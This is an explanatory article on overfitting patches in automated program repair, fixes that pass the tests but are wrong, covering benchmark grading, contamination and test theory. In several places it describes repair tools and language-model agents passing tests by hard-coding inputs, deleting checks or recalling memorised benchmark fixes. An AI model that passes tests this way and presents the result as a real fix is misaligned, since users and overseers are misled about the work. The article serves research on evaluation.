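# Overfitting patches in automated program repair: fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

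## What an overfitting patch is

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix faults in other software without a programmer writing the fix. The first widely studied tools, from around 2009, repeatedly altered a faulty program until it worked. Current tools are mostly large language models that read a code base and edit it. In both cases, a fix usually counts as a success if the repaired program passes a set of tests. Researchers call a fix that passes all the tests but is still wrong an overfitting patch. According to *ComPass* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most of the passing patches from the tools of that time were overfitting patches.

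### A bug and three tests

A bug is a difference between what a program does and what it should do. A patch is a change to the source code, usually stored as a list of lines to remove and add. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Whatever decides the expected result is called the test oracle, which can be an assertion written by a programmer, a reference program or a human reviewer. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state which of these they used, in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

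A small example is the function `is_leap(y)`, which should return true when the year `y` is a leap year. Its whole body is `return y % 4 == 0`, which is true when `y` is divisible by 4. In the Gregorian calendar, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The function is correct for 2000 but wrongly returns true for 1900.

Its test suite has three tests, which check that `is_leap(1900)` and `is_leap(2023)` return false and that `is_leap(2024)` returns true. The 1900 test is a reproduction test, which means it fails on the buggy program and should pass once the bug is fixed. The 2023 and 2024 tests already pass and should keep passing. They are regression tests, which check that a fix preserves behaviour that is already correct. The suite has no test for 2000 or 2100.

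### From candidates to a patch

The older tools work in three phases, which *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) lists as fault localisation (finding the suspicious code), patch generation and patch validation. The best-known example is GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues described in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). It takes a C program, at least one failing test and several passing ones, and searches for a patch.

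GenProg first records which statements each test executes. In the version that *Automatic Program Repair With Evolutionary Computation* describes, a statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1.0, a statement that both passing and failing tests reach gets 0.1, and the search does not modify any others. GenProg then produces variants of the program by deleting, inserting or swapping statements at the weighted places. Every inserted statement comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check in another. GenProg compiles each variant, runs the tests, scores the variant by a weighted sum of the tests it passes, discards the lower-scoring half and mutates the rest. It stops at the first variant that passes every test, then removes any edits that aren't needed to pass them.

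One of the article's worked examples is the repair of a leap-year bug. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune media players froze because a loop that converted a count of days into a year never ended on the last day of a leap year. Given two failing inputs and five passing ones, GenProg found a repair in the sixth generation of the run that the article traces. It took 42 seconds on average to produce a repair for this code fragment.

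The tests that the buggy program already passes help exclude patches that fix the bug but break other behavior. Weimer and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the greatest common divisor but loops forever on the inputs 0 and 55. A variant that prints the second number and exits gives the right answer for those inputs, 55, but for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. A single regression test on the second pair is enough to exclude this variant.

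GenProg is a generate-and-validate tool, to use the term from *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes such tools from synthesis-based ones, which turn the tests into a logical constraint and have a solver find code that satisfies it. For the leap-year function, the constraint would be that 1900 gives false, 2023 gives false and 2024 gives true. A solver that can combine the variable `y`, comparisons and whole numbers may satisfy it by adding `and y != 1900` to the existing condition. This patch, which we call patch A, hard-codes the one year in the failing test, which is all the constraint requires.

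A repair agent is a language model that starts from a piece of text describing a problem. It reads a repository (a project's stored code), edits files and runs commands in a loop until it submits a patch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents one set-up, in which the model receives the problem description, the code, a command line, file-editing tools and a budget of two million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), not counting cached ones. The model sees the output of each action before taking the next. The evaluator runs the tests that determine the result only after the model submits its patch. Epoch AI also cuts off the network and deletes the project's history after the problem report, because that history contains the human fix, which the model could copy.

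When agents have no failing test, they often write one. According to Wu and colleagues, SWE-agent can write and run reproduction code as it works, and Agentless generates reproduction tests to choose among candidate fixes. Such a test can expose a bad patch, but it can also repeat the misreading that produced the patch, because both are based on the same interpretation of the bug report.

Suppose the report reads "`is_leap(1900)` returns True, but 1900 was an ordinary year". An agent writes a test for 1900 and watches it fail. It concludes that century years are the exception, adds `and y % 100 != 0`, watches the test pass, runs the two regression tests and submits. This is patch B, and it is wrong about the year 2000. (A current model would of course know the calendar. The example stands in for the rules that no textbook contains, such as how one particular shop rounds its refunds.)

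### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

The table compares the two patches with the original function and a correct fix by the number of mistakes each makes over the 800 years from 1601 to 2400.

| Version | Returns true when | Tests passed | Years it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `y % 4 == 0` | 2 of 3 | 6 (1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200, 2300) |
| Patch A | `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900` | 3 of 3 | 5 (1700, 1800, 2100, 2200, 2300) |
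| Patch B | `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` | 3 of 3 | 2 (2000, 2400) |
| Proper fix | `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` | 3 of 3 | none |

A plausible patch passes every test run on it. A correct patch gives the intended behaviour on every input the program should handle. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. Patches A and B and the proper fix are all plausible, but A and B are overfitting.

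The term "overfitting" comes from statistics, where a model that follows its data too closely predicts new data badly. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) attributes overfitting patches to incomplete tests and notes that they can fail on held-out tests, which the repair tool had no access to while it wrote the patch. An overfitting patch may still pass some held-out tests. For example, patch B passes a test for 2100 that exposes patch A, while patch A passes a test for 2000 that exposes patch B.

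Whether a patch is plausible therefore depends on the test suite. If the 2100 test is added, patch A is no longer plausible, even though its code hasn't changed. Whether a patch is correct depends on what the program is for. If `is_leap` only ever handles birth dates from 1900 to 2050, patch A makes no mistakes and is correct, even though it is ugly. Patch B looks much more like a rule, but it still gives the wrong answer for birth dates in 2000.

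Much of the research literature uses a narrower definition. *ComPass*, for instance, counts a plausible patch as correct when it is semantically equivalent to the developers' fix, called the reference patch (or the gold or golden patch). This definition is practical because the reference patch is available, while the full intention behind a program is rarely written down. Equivalent patches behave the same way, but their code may look very different. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developers' patches. A patch can even behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct, if the difference concerns something the project never specified. A checker that requires patches to match the reference patch's incidental choices will reject correct ones, an error called false rejection.

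### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Patches A and B fail in different ways, and Yu and colleagues define the difference precisely. They divide a program's possible inputs into *I*<sub>bug</sub>, which the unpatched program handles incorrectly, and *I*<sub>correct</sub>, which it handles correctly. For the leap-year function over 1601 to 2400, *I*<sub>bug</sub> contains the six years in the table's first row and *I*<sub>correct</sub> contains the other 794. A perfect patch makes the program handle every input in *I*<sub>bug</sub> correctly without breaking its behavior on any input in *I*<sub>correct</sub>.

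A patch that repairs only some of *I*<sub>bug</sub> is an incomplete fix. Patch A, for example, repairs only one of the six faulty years. If a patch breaks any part of *I*<sub>correct</sub>, it causes a regression, which means that behaviour that was right before is now wrong. Patch B repairs all six faulty years but breaks 2000 and 2400. A patch can also be an incomplete fix and cause a regression at the same time. A version that returned false for 1900 and 2000 and otherwise left the function alone would fix one year and break another, so it would still get six years wrong.

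How much harm a patch does depends on which inputs people actually use, and a count of wrong answers over the whole range doesn't reflect this. B has the fewest wrong years of the overfitting patches here, two against A's five. But B gives a wrong answer for a year that the program handled correctly before, and that year appears in a great many records. A leaves no user worse off than before, and the next year it still gets wrong is 2100.

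One of the two faults is also easier to find by comparing the patched program with the original. The original function and patch B return different answers for the year 2000, which gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. The original and patch A both return true for 2100, so a reviewer would need to know the calendar rules to find that mistake.

### Having seen the answer

Language models brought a separate problem, called contamination, that people often mention alongside overfitting. A model may have seen a benchmark task or its solution in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case in which researchers gave GPT-5.2 a task's identifier and a fragment of a bug report about Django, a Python framework for building websites. The model named the file and function that the developers had changed and reproduced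 the condition they had added, `if username is None or password is None`.

That patch is correct, but the score now partly measures memory, so it is less useful for predicting how the model will do on code outside its training data. An overfitting patch is itself wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that either problem can occur without the other. A new task can have weak tests, and a task with strong tests can have its solution in the training data. In the running example, a solver with no training data could produce patch A, while a model that reproduces the calendar rule from memory produces the correct fix.

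Both problems sometimes occur in the same task. OpenAI describes another Django problem whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from a later Django release. A model can thus use memory to pass tests that a capable newcomer would fail. The remedies have little in common, though, because fresh tasks reduce contamination but do not improve a thin test suite, and better tests do not remove memorised answers.

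### How Defects4J and SWE-bench grade a patch

Most measurements of overfitting use one of two collections of real bugs. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released the first version of *Defects4J* with 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs, and version 3.0.1 has 854. Each bug must have a report in the project's issue tracker and a fix that the developers made in a single commit (one recorded change to the code). The maintainers then remove unrelated tidying and new features from that fix by hand. According to the Defects4J documentation, each bug must also have a triggering test, which consistently fails before the fix and passes after it.

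A repair tool working on Defects4J normally has the test that triggers the bug from the start. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) stress that this is unlike ordinary maintenance, where such a test seldom exists when a bug is reported. Researchers usually grade patches in two stages. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, then compare it with the developers' fix, by reading or with further tests, before calling it correct.

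*SWE-bench* (2023) drops the second stage. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project, from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and touched test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the developers' change, and discarded any task that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, some of them feature requests rather than bugs. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), a finished task contains the issue text, the repository as it stood before the fix, the golden patch and the tests.

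The system under evaluation gets the issue and the repository, and submits a patch. The grader then restores the original code, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the test files that the developers' pull request changed. Tests listed under `FAIL_TO_PASS` failed before the developers' fix and must now pass, so they serve as reproduction tests. Tests listed under `PASS_TO_PASS` passed both before and after the fix and must still pass, so they serve as regression tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing result counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. In the first experiments, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, working from files that a text search had selected.

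SWE-bench uses the golden patch in advance to determine which tests belong on which list, but doesn't compare submissions with it. "Resolved" on SWE-bench therefore means plausible, in the sense used above. If the leap-year function were a SWE-bench task, with 1900 under `FAIL_TO_PASS` and 2023 and 2024 under `PASS_TO_PASS`, patches A and B would both count as resolved. Real tasks have more regression tests, but often still only one reproduction test. The median task has 51 tests under `PASS_TO_PASS` and one under `FAIL_TO_PASS`.

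Most later studies use a subset called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They rated whether the issue text was too vague and whether the `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests would reject valid solutions, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the remainder. Both ratings were meant to find tasks where a good patch could unfairly fail. The developers did not rate whether a wrong patch would pass, though they could use a free comment to flag tests that were easy to game. "Verified" therefore mainly means that the tasks were screened for false rejection, and that screening missed some cases. In February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark,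 citing contamination and tests that still rejected correct fixes.

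## The theory of why passing tests does not show correctness

A benchmark that accepts every patch that passes its tests treats those tests as a specification, a description of what the program should do. But a test suite is only a partial specification, because it specifies the correct output only for the inputs it tests.

The leap-year function has 800 possible inputs between 1601 and 2400 and gives one of two answers to each, so it could behave in 2<sup>800</sup> different ways. Its three tests fix the answers for three years, which leaves 2<sup>797</sup> behaviours that pass, only one of which is correct. Each test of a new year halves that number, so only a suite covering all 800 years rules out every incorrect behaviour.

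In practice a programmer or a repair tool would never consider most of those behaviours, so a few tests can often rule out many of the wrong programs that remain. The number of tests needed depends on which programs are under consideration. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) construct two designs for the same task, each allowing 2<sup>*d*</sup> programs. Under one design, every test rules out half of the wrong programs, so *d* well-chosen tests are enough. Under the other, a test rules out at most one program, so the developer needs 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 tests. For *d* = 20, the first design requires 20 tests and the second requires 1,048,575. A coding agent usually picks the design itself, so its user cannot know beforehand whether a given test suite is big enough.

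Where the tests don't specify what a program should do, a repair tool accepts any behavior that passes. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) describes a function that should copy `n` characters and return how many it copied, but can run past the end of its buffer. Given three tests, a tool can pass them all by adding `index<3` to the loop condition, though the 3 fits only those tests and is unrelated to the function's task.

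### The undecidability argument

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, argues that overfitting is a consequence of the limits of computation and that better engineering cannot eliminate it in general.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops, known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of program behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack (*Software is infrastructure*, 2025). Correctness is such a property. Al-Bataineh concludes that no procedure can decide for every patch whether it is correct, and that no finite set of tests can establish full correctness.

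No procedure can judge whether every patch is correct, because none can determine whether every program halts. Suppose a patch to a correct leap-year function inserts, just before the function returns, a call to some unrelated program Q whose output is ignored. The patched function is correct if Q stops and hangs forever if Q does not. A procedure that could judge every patch could therefore also determine whether any given Q stops. Al-Bataineh's example contains a loop that halves even numbers and replaces an odd *n* by 3*n* + 1 until it reaches 1. An automatic termination prover returns "unknown" for it, while the example's two tests use only the inputs 4 and −5.

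The mathematics is sound, but it explains less about overfitting than the title suggests. Patches A and B overfit even though anyone who knows the calendar rule can quickly check all 800 years. The tool had the correct answers for only three of those years. Overfitting can happen whenever the tests leave out some inputs, so it would still happen if the halting problem were solvable.

Undecidability is also a worst-case result. It rules out a checker that is right about every conceivable patch, but a particular repair tool's patches could still be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Al-Bataineh accepts that engineering can reduce overfitting, and proposes reporting the proportion of the input domain that remains unverified. For the leap-year function with three tests, that is 797 out of 800. But the figure is the same for patch A, patch B and the proper fix, so it measures how much we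 don't know about a patch, not how likely the patch is to be wrong.

The argument holds even with a full specification. The calendar rule specifies the leap-year function exactly, but the problem with Q remains. The exceptions Al-Bataineh concedes are restricted kinds of program, including loop-free code and programs with finitely many inputs. For programs with finitely many inputs, the specification must also include a time limit, as most test suites do, because Q can hang on a single input. *Software is infrastructure* adds that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough to write device drivers.

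Even where no general procedure exists, someone can prove a particular patch correct. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to real repository issues. All 2,000 of its proof bundles for SWE-bench Verified pass, as do 996 of 1,064 for the larger patches of SWE-bench Pro. The proofs cover models of the one or two functions that carry the changed behaviour, not whole repositories. According to Golatkar and colleagues, the main difficulty was writing a faithful specification rather than writing the code. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build verified software in the proof language Lean, counts a task as solved only when the agent proves every specification, because an unproved one may mean either that the code is faulty or that the agent failed to find a proof. A failed proof attempt, like a passed test, therefore leaves open whether the patch is correct.

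Another way around undecidability is to ask an easier question. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) defines two patches as equivalent if they pass and fail the same tests in the repository. Without running the code, Claude Opus 4.5 judged this correctly for 93% of 200 agent-written patches, each compared with the reference patch. Half of the 200 had passed the tests and half had failed. By this definition, though, patches A and B are both equivalent to the proper fix.

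### The share of passing patches that are correct

How common overfitting patches are depends on two quantities that the undecidability argument leaves out. Let *c* be the share of a tool's candidate patches that are correct, and *b* the chance that a wrong candidate passes the tests. Assume for now that correct candidates always pass. Out of *N* candidates, *cN* are correct and pass, and *b*(1 − *c*)*N* are wrong and pass. The share of plausible patches that are correct is therefore

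*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to patches. Suppose 1% of candidates are correct and the tests catch 98% of the wrong ones, so that *c* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.02. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct, and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass. So 100 of the 298 plausible patches are correct, or about 34%. The share is this low even with a fairly strict suite because there are 99 wrong candidates for every correct one.

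| Share of candidates correct (*c*) | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.02 | *b* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

When correct candidate patches are rare, letting a tenth as many wrong ones pass the tests helps about as much as generating correct ones ten times as often. This is one reason why the overfitting rate measured on one tool is a poor guide to another tool's rate, even on the same bugs with the same tests.

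The assumption that correct code always passes often does not hold when a model writes the tests, because the expected answers may be wrong. Under the mathematical model in *CVeDRL* (2026), passing such tests raises the probability that a program is correct only if the chance that a test's expected answer is valid exceeds 1/(1 + coverage), where coverage is the average share of the program's branches that the tests exercise. At 60% coverage the threshold is 62.5%, and below it, passing lowers the probability that the program is correct.

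Golatkar and colleagues derive the same formula for a judge that checks code against an informal description, and they split *b* into two parts. The first comes from the judge's mistakes. The second comes from wrong code that the description, read literally, allows, and improving the judge can't remove it. For example, Patch A is wrong but fully satisfies the bug report, which mentions only 1900.

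Resampling doesn't make the final patch more likely to be correct either. If a tool draws new candidates until one passes, each draw has the same *c* and *b*, so the patch it ends with is correct with the probability in the table, however many draws it took. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about language models. A weak model therefore cannot match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing attempts are.

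When tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts can even lower the share of accepted patches that are correct. Suppose that *b* is 0.02 for all tasks, and that half of the candidates are correct on easy tasks and 1% on hard ones. The easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and 98% of their accepted patches are correct. Later attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks, where 34% of accepted patches are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, using a larger test suite to check correctness. When they weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared.

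When a repair agent reads the failure messages and revises its patch, each new patch depends on the earlier ones, so the formula does not apply unchanged. Feedback may raise *c*, because the agent learns about the bug, but it may also raise *b*, because the agent is now fitting its code to the tests.

### Faults on rare inputs

The value of *b* is an average over wrong patches that differ greatly in how easily a test exposes them. Patch B, which treats every century year as ordinary, is wrong for 2 of the 800 years. A test on a randomly chosen year therefore misses the fault with probability 0.9975, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9975<sup>*n*</sup>. A hundred random tests miss it 78% of the time. For a 95% chance of exposing it, the tester needs

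*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9975 ≈ 1,197.

That is more tests than there are years, because random draws repeat some years. Testing each of the 800 years once would be certain to expose the fault, but most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all. Patch A, which is wrong for five years, needs 478 random tests for the same 95% chance of being caught.

These numbers also depend on somebody supplying the right answer for each year. Tests that take their expected answers from the unpatched function can expose patch B but never patch A. Yu and colleagues found this asymmetry when they added automatically generated tests to a repair tool. The tests reduced regressions but did very little about incomplete fixes.

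A person who knows the calendar would test the year 2000. Good testers look for boundaries and exceptions, and one well-chosen input can reveal as much as a thousand random ones. But it is hard to know where to look, particularly when later steps in a program hide an earlier mistake. Golatkar and colleagues describe a chain of *n* small steps in which each faulty version gives a wrong final answer on just one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs. With 30 steps, certainty takes more than a billion tests of the whole chain, but only 120 if the tester can check each step separately. They also asked agents to rebuild existing programs. The agents could run the original on any input to see the right answer, yet the rebuilt programs passed only 61.5% of the hidden tests.

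### Plausible and correct patches in two search spaces

The formula takes *c* and *b* as inputs. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the patches that two leading tools of the time, SPR and Prophet, could produce. Both tools search the same set of possible patches for C programs. SPR tries them in an order that its designers set by hand, while Prophet orders them using a statistical model trained on patches by human developers. Both can add a condition such as "this variable is not equal to K", where K is a value the variable took in a failing run. Patch A has this form.

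The study used 69 real defects from eight large open-source programs and varied the search space in 16 ways. For 45 defects, no version of the space contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one, and the maximum for any defect was four. Long and Rinard judged correctness themselves, and every patch they accepted matched the developers' own.

Long and Rinard then ran Prophet and SPR for up to 12 hours on each of those 24 defects. In the standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the 11 defects outside PHP, of which 7 were correct (0.3%). For the 13 PHP defects it found 285, of which 18 were correct (6%). SPR's results were similar, with 8 correct of 2,558 and 15 of 197. Long and Rinard attribute the gap to PHP's larger test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while none of the others has more than 773. But the programs and bugs also differ,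 so the suites may not explain the whole gap. The counts also leave out the 45 defects that had no correct patch to find, so they overstate the share of both tools' plausible patches that are correct.

A natural response is to enlarge the search space to include correct patches for more bugs. Long and Rinard raised the number of statements the tools could alter from 200 to 2,000 and allowed more complex conditions and replacements. The table shows the results for defects that had a correct patch in the space.

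| Tool and search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | Nothing found in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet repaired nine fewer. Some of the loss occurred because a larger space takes longer to search. The rest comes from what Long and Rinard call blocking, where the tool finds a wrong patch that passes the tests before it reaches the correct one, and stops. One of their intermediate settings isolates this effect. With 200 statements and only the richer conditions added, Prophet lost no further bugs to the time limit, but the number of correct first patches fell from 15 to 11. In the programs other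 than PHP, the number of plausible patches rose from 2,564 to 10,968.

Prophet did so well in the standard space because of its ranking, even though nearly all its plausible patches were wrong. For the defects outside PHP, a developer who reviewed up to ten of its patches per bug would have found a correct one for five bugs, compared with an expected 2.1 if the patches were in random order. The information used for ranking came from old human patches, not from the tests. Language models bring much more information of this kind, so their *c* should be far higher. Wu and colleagues rightly caution that the ratios Long and Rinard measured are specific to those two tools. Blocking can still occur in any system that stops at the first patch that passes the tests.

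### Comparisons that tests cannot settle

Using the formula on real data requires knowing which patches are correct, and often nobody has checked. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, examines an archive of 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Defects4J bugs, written by versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The archive labels 1,544 candidates correct because they match the developers' fix or human reviewers approved them. Reviewers rejected 1,302, and 2,171 have no label. Almost all the rest failed to compile or failed a test. Anywhere from 31% to 74% of the plausible patches could be correct, depending on how many of the unlabelled ones are.

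More testing can narrow such a range from one side only, because a failed test shows that a patch is wrong (if the test itself is right), but passing tests don't show that a patch is correct unless they cover every input. Nafis uses an example to work out what this means for comparing repair techniques. Two techniques, A and B (unrelated to the leap-year patches), each choose one patch for each of four bugs.

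| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong |
| 2 | same patch as B | same patch as A |
| 3 | unknown (*a*) | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | unknown (*b*) |

Let *a* and *b* now stand for the two unknown patches, with the value 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Bug 2 adds the same amount to both scores, so A's success rate minus B's is (1 + *a* − *b*)/4. This difference ranges from 0, if *a* is wrong and *b* is correct, to 50 percentage points, if *a* is correct and *b* is wrong. Nafis calls this range the decision interval. A comparison is decided if its interval excludes zero and open otherwise. This one is open because the two techniques might be tied.

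If a new test shows that *b* is wrong, the difference becomes (1 + *a*)/4, which is at least 25 percentage points, and A wins whether or not *a* is correct. If the test instead shows that *a* is wrong, the difference becomes (1 − *b*)/4, which could still be zero. So only *b* is worth testing, and we can work that out before running any new tests.

Without bug 1, the difference is (*a* − *b*)/3, which lies between −33 and +33 points. Testing might show that *b* is wrong, which narrows the range to between 0 and +33, or that both patches are wrong, which makes the result a tie. No sequence of tests can show that A is ahead, because that would require evidence that *a* is correct, which a reviewer or a proof could provide.

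The general rule follows from the difference between the techniques if every unknown patch is wrong. Refuting a patch with a test doesn't change this difference, and each end of the interval either stays where it is or moves towards it. If the difference is zero, the interval will always include zero, however long the testing goes on. Nafis calls this the refutation limit. It applies whenever the patches already known to be correct favour neither technique, which is likely when both are good at finding the developers' own fix.

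Nafis ran into this limit in practice. The archive's labels decided 12 of 16 comparisons between one method of choosing patches and its rivals. One of the remaining four had an all-wrong value of zero, and three test campaigns totalling 34.7 hours of computing could not decide it. A 0.8-hour re-run of copies of the developers' fix that the archive had recorded as failing did decide it. Of the 71 copies that gave a clear result, 68 passed the tests that reveal the bug, so the recorded failures were mostly due to errors in the test set-up. Nafis later published predictions for eight open comparisons before starting another campaign, and all eight were correct.

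The same reasoning applies to leaderboards such as SWE-bench, which count a patch as resolved if it passes all the tests. Nafis points out that the resulting score is what an agent would get if every passing patch were correct, and validly refuting more of them can only lower it.

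## Re-examined patches from repair tools before language models

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Two later tools were evaluated on bugs from the same collection, and their developers reported fixes for 24 of 24 bugs with RSRepair and 54 of 105 with AE. All three evaluations counted a bug as fixed if the patched program passed its tests. Two 2015 papers checked whether such patches were correct. One re-ran and read the archived patches, and the other ran new patches on tests that the tools had not used.

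### A search with little to guide it

GenProg keeps the program variants that pass more tests, which helps only if partial fixes pass more tests than variants that are no closer to a fix. For most of the 105 bugs, the unpatched program failed only one test, so a variant could score higher only by passing every test. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, point out that genetic search can then easily become random search. RSRepair searches randomly by design, trying single edits and dropping each candidate at its first failed test. Its developers reported that it found patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg.

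RSRepair and AE, like GenProg, can only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the program, so they cannot produce most human fixes. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 human commits in which only 3% to 17% of the changes could have been made using just existing lines.

### Re-running the archived patches

Qi and colleagues applied the archived patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. For RSRepair, they checked only the first five patches per bug.

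| Tool | Patches checked | Plausible | Correct | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches were implausible, meaning that they gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests used to screen them. GenProg had accepted them because of faults in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which conventionally means "no error", so a patched program could write a ruined image and still pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 were implausible.

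The PHP developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched copy of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the test script. The harness checked only part of the exit code and counted some of these crashes as passes. GenProg's developers had reported patches for 28 PHP bugs, but only 5 of those bugs had a plausible patch.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 105 were overfitting. Depending on what is counted, GenProg's success rate was therefore 1% of reported patches, 5% of plausible patches, or 11% of the 18 bugs with a plausible patch. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in each patch they called wrong, which makes their verdicts unusually firm.

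They then asked whether better tests would have led GenProg to better patches. They repaired the harness, added the fault-exposing tests and re-ran GenProg on every combination of bug and random seed that had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to rule those out, it found no patches. The stronger tests eliminated the wrong patches, but GenProg could generate few correct ones. The search space of SPR, the tool whose patch counts appear in the previous section, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

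### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Qi and colleagues read the plausible patches and found that 104 of GenProg's 110, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27 amounted to a single deletion, or to a `return` or `exit` statement that skipped some code. Often only one test exercised the faulty feature, so a patch could pass the whole suite by disabling that feature.

Some of these deletions were dangerous. In one libtiff bug, a check for integer overflow rejected input it should have allowed. The test suite covered that mistake but had no test with input the check should reject. The tools removed the check, which brought back an earlier version's security hole and let a remote attacker run code. Patches for a gzip bug left the compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

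Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how far deletion alone could go. It can remove a statement or block, force an `if` to take one branch, or insert an early `return`, and it accepts a patch that passes all the tests. On the same 105 bugs, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools. It checked at most 1,700 candidate patches per bug and, unlike GenProg, didn't need a developer to name the file to patch.

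Kali works best as a control. If a tool that cannot write new logic matches the scores of tools that search tens of thousands of candidate patches, those scores are weak evidence of an ability to repair programs. Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they thought it could help developers locate bugs, since many of its patches changed the same line or function as the human fix.

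Deleting code is more likely to pass the tests when they barely cover the broken feature, and Qi and colleagues expected it to pass less often with more thorough test suites. The share of correct patches was also low outside these C programs. They cite a study of GenProg, Kali and a third tool, Nopol, on Java bugs from Defects4J, which found only 8 of 42 plausible patches to be undoubtedly correct.

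### Tests the tools had not seen

The second 2015 paper, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, was written by Smith, Barr and colleagues, including one of GenProg's developers. They wanted programs with two independent and thorough test suites, so that a tool could use one for repair while the other stayed hidden. Large real programs rarely have two such suites, so they used homework from an introductory C course. Their collection holds 998 faulty versions of six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long.

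The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text, choosing an input for each kind of case. The other came mostly from running KLEE on the instructor's solution. KLEE analyses a program and generates inputs to reach its branches. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) all or part of the instructor's suite, and made 20 attempts per setting with different random seeds. GenProg produced at least one passing patch for 466 of the 778 versions that failed some instructor test, and RSRepair did so for 444.

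The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the hidden tests, so at least half of the patches failed at least a quarter of those tests and were wrong somewhere. The exact share of correct patches can't be calculated from the median.

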